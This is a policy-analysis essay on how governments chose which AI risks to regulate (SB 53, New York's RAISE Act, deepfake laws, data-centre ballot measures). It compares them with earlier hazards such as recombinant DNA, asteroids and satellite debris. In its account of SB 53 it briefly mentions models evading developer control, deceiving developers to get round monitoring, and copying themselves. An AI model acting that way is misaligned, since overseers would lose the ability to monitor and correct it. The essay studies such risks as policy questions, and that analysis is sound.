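California's SB 53 is the nation's first law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It concerns disasters in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises three ways for this to happen:

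- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

California's cyber category is closer to loss of control than to misuse. If a criminal directs a model through every step of an attack on a power station, the attack seems to fall outside California's definition, because a human was supervising. The EU Code, by contrast, covers models that make hacking easier for people.

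Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts as an incident if it kills or injures someone. If a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, that can count even if nobody is harmed, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, deepfakes and electricity use. The law includes workers mainly by giving labour organisations three seats on a 14-member body that would plan a public computing cluster.

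New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, applies only to large developers of frontier models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted while both were still bills. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators also took up a frontier-AI bill, SB 315.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mentioned nearly all of the seven problems but imposed no duties by itself. It called for screening orders of synthetic DNA and testing frontier models for cyber and weapons risks. It also recommended research on controlling AI systems, more to make them reliable for military and commercial use than to prevent them from escaping human control. It proposed retraining for workers and a research hub to study AI's effect on jobs. On discrimination, it went in the opposite direction, telling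 federal officials to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from their guidance on AI risk. The problem it identified with data centres was that America was building them too slowly.

Washington has done more about sexual deepfakes than about any other AI risk. The Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2, made it a federal crime in May 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. In Britain, Ofcom fined the operator of a site that generates fake nudes £50,000 in November 2025 for not checking users' ages. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok.

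Governments have acted against cyber misuse and discrimination mostly by enforcing older laws. In October 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a man who had used chatbots to help him write malicious software. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants, although a simple age filter may not count as AI.

### Data centres on the ballot

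Whether a data centre is an AI problem depends on who describes it. Data centres still do mostly ordinary cloud computing, but AI is the main reason for building new ones, according to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026). Local opponents talked mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Town councils were used to these subjects and could refuse permission without taking a view on AI. In December 2025, for example, the council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously refused to rezone land for an AI data centre, although former senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it.

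On 3 November 2026, local voters decided 41 measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 proposals that would have favoured data centres. The total slightly overstates how sweeping the result was, because nine of the 40 measures had no legal force and another four concerned separate pieces of land in one town, Wilmington, Ohio.

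Some restrictions were severe, such as a ten-year ban in Kansas on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The most common approach was to cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether these thresholds have a clear technical basis. But a cap in this range does roughly separate what people consider a normal data centre from the enormous new ones. It is a good example of what Kingdon meant by an indicator, because it turns a vague objection to size into a number that officials can check.

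Companies have begun to argue on their opponents' terms, much as federal agencies did in the debate over paperwork. Shortly after the election, an industry group published a "Good Actor Pledge", whose signatories promise to cover their own power costs and use as little water as they can.

A vote does not always stop construction, because state law often protects projects that already have permission. In Adams County, Ohio, where Amazon is building a data centre, voters gave a township new zoning powers. WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026) reports that residents then asked the trustees for a one-year moratorium, that the trustees took no action, and that Amazon's lawyers said they would seek permission to continue under the new rules.

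The two exceptions are weaker than they look. People in Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). But the measure also covered other large projects and would not have affected the data centre already planned there, and the mayor objected to treating the result as a referendum on data centres. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that was already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). That vote was on financing, not on whether to build, as McCauley (2026) had explained beforehand in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

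In most places that held votes, people had already organised, so these places don't represent the whole country. Polls also show opposition, though weaker. Six in ten American adults told the Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). It is much harder to tell how many of them were worried about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer.

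### Scoring the seven problems

The table scores each problem on five features that, according to problem-definition theory, help a problem gain government attention. A score of 2 means the problem clearly has the feature, 1 means it partly has it or people dispute whether it does, and 0 means it lacks it. The scores describe the situation before the laws discussed above gave anyone new powers.

| Problem | Blameable cause | Identifiable victims | Measurable indicator | Agency with a tool | Organised advocates | Total | Highest step by June 2026 |
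|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and harm to children | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Enforcement |
| Data-centre power and land use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Enforcement |
| Discrimination | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Enforcement |
| Cyber misuse | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | Enforcement |
| Job loss | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Mention |
| Biological and chemical misuse | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Binding duty |
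| Loss of control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Binding duty |

Discrimination scores 1 for cause because the employer usually meant no harm. Cyber misuse scores 1 for advocates because security companies mostly sell protection and seldom campaign. Biological misuse scores 0 for victims because no publicly known attack has depended on AI. It scores 1 for an agency because existing bodies control germs and chemicals but not AI models. For loss of control, researchers can test for abilities such as whether a model can copy itself, but they don't agree on how to measure the likelihood that people will lose control.

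The four problems with the highest totals all reached enforcement and the other three did not, roughly as the theories predict. This result is partly circular, because enforcement requires an agency with the power to enforce, and having such an agency is one of the five features scored. That feature nearly guarantees the highest step. Without the agency column, job loss and cyber misuse would have the same total, although job loss got a mention and cyber misuse led to prosecutions. The advocates column barely distinguishes the problems, since six of the seven score 2.

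The theory doesn't fit the risks at the bottom of the table well. Job loss has more of the features that help a risk gain government attention than biological misuse or loss of control, but much less law addresses it. Loss of control had no victims and no agency, yet lawmakers on two continents imposed binding duties to address it before any large incident.

### How loss of control got into law early

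The EU Code and SB 53 both put loss of control on a short list of risks with weapons and cyberattacks, so legislators never had to vote on it by itself. Developers follow the same procedure for every risk on the list. They assess the risk, write down their precautions and report what goes wrong. Once lawmakers had accepted this procedure for biological weapons, it was easy to add another risk. A separate law on loss of control would have needed its own support, and it might well have failed.

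In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream also had a tested proposal ready. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily published safety frameworks, and the problem was uneven reporting. The policy window opened without a disaster. ChatGPT showed people what the technology could do, which seems to have had some of the effect of a focusing event, although it harmed almost nobody at first. An impressive product launch does not fit easily into Kingdon's list of what brings problems to officials' attention.

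The resulting duties are light. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with revenue above $500 million, at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut their models down completely. A weak agency and absent victims may affect how strong a duty is more than whether a risk gets on the list. The four-step scale can't show this because it counts all duties the same, however strong they are.

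### Why job loss got so little

Job loss has identifiable victims who can vote, and trade unions speak for them. It is still hard to define as an AI problem, because a dismissed worker often cannot show that AI was the reason. Her employer may have lost customers, or may be using AI as a respectable excuse for cuts it wanted anyway. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs to say whether automation contributed. This indicator depends on the employers, who have the most to lose from answering honestly.

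Blame is also hard to assign. A firm that replaces its translators with software can say that its competitors did so first, and its customers enjoy lower prices. Stone considered complex causes like this weak in politics. The remedies would also redistribute money from many people who gain a little to a smaller number who lose a lot.

Governments already have tools for unemployment, which may have reduced the demand for new ones. American employers with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, whatever the reason, and people who lose their jobs can claim benefits. An official who sees unemployment as one problem with many causes has little reason to write a law about just one of them. However, governments also had general laws against discrimination, and the EU still wrote special rules for hiring software. Having an existing tool can evidently lead officials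 either to take up a new problem or to treat it as already handled, and mandate fit does not predict which they will do.

California's legislature twice tried to protect jobs directly by voting to require a human operator in heavy driverless lorries, as the Teamsters union wanted, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI in their contract by going on strike in 2023. A union with enough members in one industry may reasonably prefer a contract to a statute. Politicians more typically offer measures like those Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026, which included a retraining fund and, with Senator Mike Rounds, a commission to study the changing economy.

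### Better evidence

The strength of the evidence largely explains why officials acted on deepfakes and discrimination, since anyone can look at a fake image or compare how often two groups get interviews. But it doesn't explain well why they acted on loss of control, if Boine is right that legislators had hardly any evidence when they wrote the rules on systemic risk.

Disagreements about AI risks may have little to do with evidence about the present. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, who include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Guests who disagreed about existential risk or jobs differed over what would cause what and what would happen next, but seldom over current facts. For instance, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs but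 disagreed about whether the labour market would correct itself.

The same study offers a rough check on whether expert agreement leads to laws. Koçak and her co-authors paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different podcast guests and asked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82 percent of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 37 percent on jobs. If governments waited for experts to agree, job loss should have moved further towards legislation than loss of control. This is only weak evidence against the idea that expert agreement leads to laws, because podcast guests are not the experts whom officials consult and existential risk is a broader subject than loss of control.

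### Company lobbying

Another explanation is that companies decide which risks governments regulate. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that large AI companies talk up the risk of catastrophe to obtain rules that would burden smaller rivals. SB 53 gives this some support, because it requires what the leading companies said they were already doing, and Anthropic endorsed it. But most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which is not what a company trying to burden smaller rivals would ask for.

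The votes on data centres are a harder test of the idea that money decides such questions. Technology companies and their allies won only one of 41 votes. They outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). That figure comes from one side of the campaign and may be too high, but if money were decisive, the companies should still have won more often. More than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives, and lobbyists probably have much less influence over a petition than over a committee.

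Lobbying does more to explain how strict a law's duties are than which risks it covers. Industry opposition helped defeat SB 1047, and the law that replaced it was milder, but both covered loss of control.

### Expert networks

Loss of control is the risk that best supports the view that well-connected experts set the agenda. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) described a new interest group in Washington, many of whose members had ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good. He held about a dozen meetings with people loosely connected to the group and found that fear of an existential catastrophe motivated nearly all of them. Rinehart, who thinks that governments should tolerate more risk from AI, was critical of the group. He thought they were strikingly ignorant of the law and doubted that SB 1047 would survive in court.

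In Europe, Boine credits such experts with the computing threshold, although she cites no documents or interviews showing whom legislators consulted. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about losing control of AI, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code. The early draft's treatment of discrimination also suggests these experts' influence, since a group concerned mainly with catastrophes would be more willing to rank discrimination lower.

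In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then appointed a group of experts to advise him. SB 53 was meant to turn the group's recommendations into law, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Concern about loss of control therefore stayed on the agenda after a review that its strongest advocates did not run. The network may have made the idea respectable among people outside it, or those people may have reached the same view by themselves.

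Some problems that governments did not take up also had networks behind them. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared believers in existential risk with two rival groups, enthusiasts who want AI to advance as fast as possible and critical scholars who stress present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. They suggest that each group's ideas can narrow the policies that governments consider, but they analysed only one manifesto from each group and did not trace the wording of any law back to a manifesto. The critical scholars were at least as prominent as the AI safety researchers in 2020 and can fairly claim some influence on the AI Act's high-risk list. Even so, the exploitation of workers did not become a comparable category.

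Experts seem to have the most influence when a law is technical, few voters are paying attention, and legislators need a definition quickly. They had the least influence on data centres, where residents could see the building site.

### Competition with China

Boine also argues that a story about a race with China has shaped American policy. In 2016 and 2017 a program from Google's DeepMind beat the world's best players of Go, an ancient Chinese board game. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. China published an ambitious AI strategy in July 2017. A commission that Congress set up then warned that the United States was unprepared, and in 2022 Congress passed a law with $52 billion in subsidies for making computer chips. Boine observes that the Chinese strategy did not mention the United States, and that Canada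 had published an AI strategy before China did.

This explanation accounts for much of what the federal government did, including its emphasis on cyberattacks and weapons, the lack of federal duties on developers, and its wish to build data centres quickly. President Trump said that communities which reject data centres are destined to become "backwards and poor". The appeal to the race did not persuade voters in Ohio and Kansas. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously despite the race, perhaps because nobody thought a law against fake nudes would make America less competitive. The explanation tells us little about the EU's choices, and it accounts better for the risks Washington left alone than for those other governments took up.

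### Can these theories be wrong?

A sceptic could object that problem-definition theory would have explained any result. Researchers can attribute the inclusion of loss of control in the Code to skilled advocates and a ready proposal, but they could also have attributed its exclusion to the absence of victims and agencies. Stone's categories make this easier, because someone who already knows that a problem failed to gain attention can easily call its cause complex.

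The table above is open to the same objection. Whoever scored it knew the outcomes, and small changes to the scores would change how well they match those outcomes. New York employers have to answer the question about automation, so a generous scorer could say that job loss had already reached the third step. Its total of 7 would then fall between the totals for the problems that reached enforcement and those for the two others with binding duties, and the worst misfit would disappear. A scorer could also give loss of control 2 for an agency by counting the EU's AI Office, though the office has powers only because of the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Five features with three possible scores each allow 243 combinations, and seven cases can't show which features matter.

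For a fair test, researchers would have to decide before looking at any outcome what counts as an identifiable victim, how to treat older laws, which governments to include and when to stop counting. They should also state in advance which result would count against the theory. For instance, they could agree to give it up, at least for AI, if problems with both a culprit and an agency were no more likely to gain government attention than problems with neither.

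They would also have to include failures. Vetoed bills such as SB 1047 are fairly easy to find, but harms that no legislator took up are much harder, because they leave no bill, hearing or press release. A catalogue of AI risks that researchers compiled for another purpose, like the one at MIT, would be a better place to start than a list of laws.

Two or more people should then score each risk independently, without knowing the outcome, as suggested earlier for the state reports, and report how often they agreed. Blind scoring may be impossible for well-known risks, since anyone qualified to judge deepfakes has probably heard that they are illegal. The scorers could instead read short descriptions with the names and dates removed, or score risks in countries they know little about. Rival explanations, such as lobbying spending, contacts between experts and officials, and the quality of the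 evidence, should also be scored before anyone looks at the laws. A theory of causal stories would have to predict the outcome better than these do.

Predictions about pending bills would avoid hindsight. Crowell & Moring list proposals on data centres, frontier models, cybersecurity and workers for the Congress that meets in January 2027. The scores in the table imply that a law on data centres will pass before one that compensates workers who lose their jobs to AI. If Congress passes the compensation law and drops the one on data centres, that outcome will be difficult to explain with the theories in their current form.

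## How have governments treated earlier hazards before and after the first disaster?

Lawmakers in Europe and California imposed duties concerning loss of control over AI before it had caused a disaster. Governments have acted early on other hazards too. The United States stockpiled drugs for an influenza pandemic that had not started, and it pays astronomers to look for asteroids that might hit Earth. More often, governments act only after a disaster, and sometimes they do little even then.

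### Problems without victims

In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, the political scientist Rob DeLeo calls a harm of this kind an anticipatory problem. It is a projected harm that people worry about because it could be catastrophic, whereas most policy problems become apparent through harm that is already happening. DeLeo examined how the US government dealt with nanotechnology (the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules), pandemic influenza and global warming.

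Advocates of preparing for a future pandemic have no victims who can testify before Congress. For influenza, they could cite cases abroad instead. By the end of 2005, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected about 150 people, nearly all of them in East and Southeast Asia, and killed about half. Although no American had caught it, President George W. Bush asked Congress in November 2005 for $7.1 billion to prepare, and Congress provided $3.8 billion the next month. Hurricane Katrina had embarrassed the administration two months before the request, which probably helped the advocates.

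Climate scientists had measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, but a limit on emissions would have cost large, well-organised industries a lot of money. A bill to impose one passed the US House by 219 to 212 in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. Nanotechnology had no comparable indicator, because nobody knew how many people had breathed in engineered particles or what the particles did to them. Advocates relied on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified food. Congress passed a law in 2003 that paid for research, including some on risks, but imposed no duties on manufacturers.

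DeLeo complained to Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, that legislators expect officials to stave off threats but don't give them the money and means to do so. Legislators have reasons for holding back. According to an essay published by UPEN, a network of British universities, the benefits of prevention are hard to measure while its political drawbacks are clear, and the task can seem impossible within a term of four or five years. If a precaution works, nothing happens, and voters may conclude that the money was wasted.

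Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster. In February 1976 a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the program because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The pandemic never came. Ford's decision was defensible on the evidence he had, but later officials could easily conclude from it that waiting is safer.

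### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus, SV40, caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. This account of what happened from then until the first official rules relies mostly on Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so he was writing partly about his own agency.

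People disagreed from the start about what the problem was. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such experiments. Many of them were thinking about engineering human beings, while Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards, according to an account quoted in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). The public often saw the problem as human engineering too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of these debates, quotes a 1975 *New York Times* article that connected the research with altering human characteristics and creating "armies of obedient slaves".

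Berg's definition prevailed among the scientists. In June 1973, researchers at a conference in New Hampshire heard that an enzyme could join DNA from different sources, making "recombinant" DNA. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974, his committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory body and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

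About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. The participants mostly discussed containment, or how to keep a dangerous organism inside the laboratory. Physical containment meant sealed rooms and filtered air. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment, which meant using microbes too weakened to survive outside. Combining the two methods let the scientists argue about which precautions each experiment needed instead of whether to do the experiment.

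On the third evening a panel of lawyers frightened the scientists. One lawyer suggested that the US secretary of labor might have the final say over their research, because laboratory accidents harm employees. Defining the problem as workplace safety would have been reasonable, and it would have put a different agency in charge. Fredrickson thinks the prospect made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and at noon the next day only four or five people voted against it.

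The day after the conference ended, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which matched the level of containment to the supposed danger of each experiment. The NIH needed no new law because it could make compliance a condition of its grants. It also had expert committees and safety procedures for tumour viruses that it could adapt.

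The dispute continued after this quick agreement. On the day the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated banning all such research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council settled for a temporary moratorium and a review by a board of residents, who eventually let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. Congress considered several bills but passed none, so the federal rules remained voluntary for companies. The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, as researchers learned that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic.

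#### What containment left out

Treating the hazards as a problem of containment left out organisms released on purpose. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference explicitly excluded biological weapons and ethics from the agenda, and hardly touched on ecology, patents or the effects on farmers. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

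The omission of weapons now looks especially odd because the treaty that bans biological weapons came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But diplomats had negotiated the treaty, and scientists had organised the conference. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have connected the two, but he did not attend the conference. Cobb thinks he would have helped the participants understand the threat. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that included genetic engineering. Guidelines for American grant-holders could not have stopped that programme, but discussing weapons at Asilomar might have alerted more scientists to the possibility of one.

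Jasanoff and her co-authors also treat the later fights over genetically modified crops as a public reopening of questions that Asilomar had closed. This claim is harder to establish. The 1976 guidelines did forbid releasing modified organisms into the environment, although the NIH later allowed exceptions. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a field test because the agency had not properly assessed its environmental effects. European consumers might well have rejected modified food in the 1990s even if scientists had discussed it at Asilomar in 1975.

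Defenders and critics of the Asilomar conference agree that restricting it had practical benefits. At a reunion 25 years later, the consensus was that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately limited it to safety, according to the reunion's organiser in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The historian Sheldon Krimsky, who criticised the choice of participants and the lack of public involvement, admitted that a more open process would have risked losing control of the issues. They disagree about whether a workable answer on safety was worth postponing the other questions.

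The narrow definition also partly failed to do what it was meant to do. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, noticed that few of those present had ever handled dangerous germs and called them "innocents abroad". Inviting more specialists in infectious disease would have been easy and might have spared researchers some unnecessary precautions.

### Counting asteroids

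Asteroids have killed hardly anyone in recorded history, but a large one could kill most of humanity. Scientists began to take the hazard seriously in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed about 700,000 kilometres from the Earth, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. Congress then asked NASA to study how to find such objects. NASA's 1992 report recommended six new telescopes, but no one funded them.

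In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. The same month, the House science committee asked NASA how it could catalogue, within ten years, all the asteroids and comets more than a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects of that size within a decade. An impact by one of them would probably damage the climate, and therefore harvests, worldwide.

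This goal gave officials an unusually good indicator. Astronomers could estimate that there were about a thousand such objects, so they could report every year what share they had found. A programme that only prepared for an impact would have had no results to show for its money until an asteroid came. This programme could show measurable progress without an impact, which largely solved the difficulty that UPEN describes. It also reduced the risk in one sense, because although finding an asteroid does not move it, each one that astronomers found and ruled out left fewer that might hit Earth.

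NASA was well suited to own the asteroid problem but not eager to. It already had astronomers, grants and telescopes, and the Air Force lent a telescope that made many of the early discoveries. But NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search for much of the 2000s, and it met the first goal two or three years late. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90 percent of the objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. NASA warned that it did not have enough money, and it had found only about 40 percent by the deadline.

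On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded high above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave broke thousands of windows and injured about 1,500 people, but killed nobody. Neither survey goal covered asteroids that small, and telescopes on the ground could not have detected this one because it came from the direction of the sun. Committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings the next month.

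Chelyabinsk probably explains only part of what followed. NASA's spending on its search for asteroids had already risen to about $20 million in 2012, before the explosion, and it reached $40 million in 2014. In September 2014 NASA's inspector general criticised the programme for relying on a single official at headquarters to oversee a loose collection of projects. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016 and put that same official, Lindley Johnson, in charge. In a 2022 test, it changed a small asteroid's course by crashing a spacecraft into it.

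The explosion therefore helped an existing programme to grow. Responsibility for the problem was already assigned, and nobody had to be persuaded that asteroids were real. The programme also had no natural opponents, because no industry makes money from asteroid impacts. Even so, NASA repeatedly postponed the space telescope best suited to meeting the 2005 goal, and its planned launch slipped to 2027 at the earliest. Even a hazard with a good indicator can get lower priority than one that voters care about.

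### Satellite debris, a hazard without an owner

Broken satellites and old rockets are a useful comparison because they too are objects in space that people can count. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, predicted that satellites would start to collide as they became more numerous, possibly before 2000. Each collision would scatter fragments that made further collisions more likely, until a belt of debris surrounded the Earth.

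NASA set up an office to study debris the following year, and the US military kept a catalogue of the larger pieces. But no American agency had general authority over what private satellites did in orbit. The Federal Aviation Administration licensed launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission licensed the radio, and another agency licensed cameras that photographed the Earth. NASA could set rules only for its own missions. Under international law, a dead satellite also remains under the control of the country that registered it, so nobody else may remove it without that country's permission. This arrangement resembles the one May and colleagues found for ocean health.

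On 10 February 2009, a working American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided above Siberia and produced about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. The U.S. military then began warning many more satellite operators about close approaches, and several operators started an association to share their satellites' positions. The collision did not lead the government to make one agency responsible for the problem. In 2018 President Trump told the Department of Commerce to take over the warnings. Its service began with a few trial users in 2024, and the White House proposed cancelling it the next year.

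The communications regulator has gone furthest, through its radio licences. Since 2004 it has required applicants to say how they will limit debris, and in 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite too low. The agency has stretched a mandate written for something else, but it still cannot make anyone clean up existing debris.

Nobody died in the collision, and the satellites that people rely on mostly kept working. If a collision had killed astronauts, Congress might have made someone responsible for the problem within months. The case shows only that a correct prediction, a good count and a first accident together were not enough to make Congress do this.

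### Why disasters change policy in some fields

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied what happens after a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they affect politics quite differently, according to Reda's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*. He also found that disasters affecting more people did not put more pressure on elected officials.

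Birkland's model explains how much attention a disaster receives by the news coverage, the deaths and damage, the area affected, the number of people who speak up about it, and their attitude to existing policy. According to lecture slides on the book at MIT OpenCourseWare, the model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland also found that witnesses at congressional hearings on hurricanes talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not the hearing concerned a particular storm. Witnesses at earthquake hearings talked about relief when a particular earthquake had prompted the hearing, but otherwise mostly discussed the federal programme to reduce earthquake damage.

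The difference came from whether experts pushed for measures to reduce damage. Seismologists and engineers had studied earthquakes for decades and wanted safer buildings, so they came to Congress even when there had been no recent earthquake. Meteorologists forecast hurricanes, but Birkland saw "no discernible advocacy coalition" for reducing the damage. Politicians were left to deal with the aftermath, mostly by handing out money. Congress created a programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977 but did not create one for windstorms until 2004. Hurricanes did lead to stricter building codes in some places, so the contrast is one of degree.

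Industrial accidents also involve people who may have to pay for the damage. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field, and that groups then try to widen the issue or contain it. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. By then, Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for some 14 years, and environmental groups already knew what they wanted. Television showed oil-covered birds and otters every night, and Exxon was easy to blame. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without a dissenting vote in 1990.

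The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 released little radiation and left little visible damage to film. Opponents of nuclear power said it had nearly been a catastrophe, while the industry said the safety systems had worked. Both sides were well organised, so they fought over what the accident meant. Regulators tightened their requirements, but the larger argument about nuclear power continued much as before.

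Birkland compared only four hazards, so it is difficult to rule out that the kind of hazard affects whether organised groups form. Nobody can forecast an earthquake in time to evacuate a city, so people who want to save lives have to work on buildings beforehand. Hurricanes give several days' warning, so evacuation is a reasonable alternative and lobbying for stronger roofs is less urgent. If so, organised groups would still matter, but advocates could not expect to create them for any hazard they chose. Birkland also measured attention and testimony, which may not lead to fewer deaths.

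### What the early responses have in common

The table compares four of the hazards that people recognised in advance.

| Hazard | What people could count | Agency with a ready tool | Who would bear the cost | Main response before a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Very little | NIH, through research grants | Researchers, who proposed the limits themselves | Containment rules for funded laboratories |
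| Asteroid impact | Share of large objects found | NASA, through astronomy | Taxpayers, at first a few million dollars a year | A survey with a deadline |
| Pandemic influenza | Human infections abroad | Health department, through vaccine and drug contracts | Taxpayers, several billion dollars | Stockpiles and vaccine factories |
| Satellite debris | Pieces large enough to track | None with general authority in orbit | Satellite operators | Mostly voluntary guidelines |

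For each of the first three hazards, an agency could start work without new powers and, unlike with climate change, no rich industry stood to lose from the remedy. A good indicator helped NASA, but the NIH managed without one, and the one for satellite debris had little effect. Persistent experts mattered in every case. For example, Berg spent four years on recombinant DNA, and astronomers spent most of the 1990s asking for a proper survey.

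People remember these few cases partly because governments acted. A condition that the successes share might be just as common among failures. Scientists must have warned about many hazards that had a willing agency and no opponents, but on which governments still did not act because a minister was busy or a budget was tight. As with AI risks, a fairer sample would start from a list of warnings, such as those the National Academy of Sciences gave in the 1970s.

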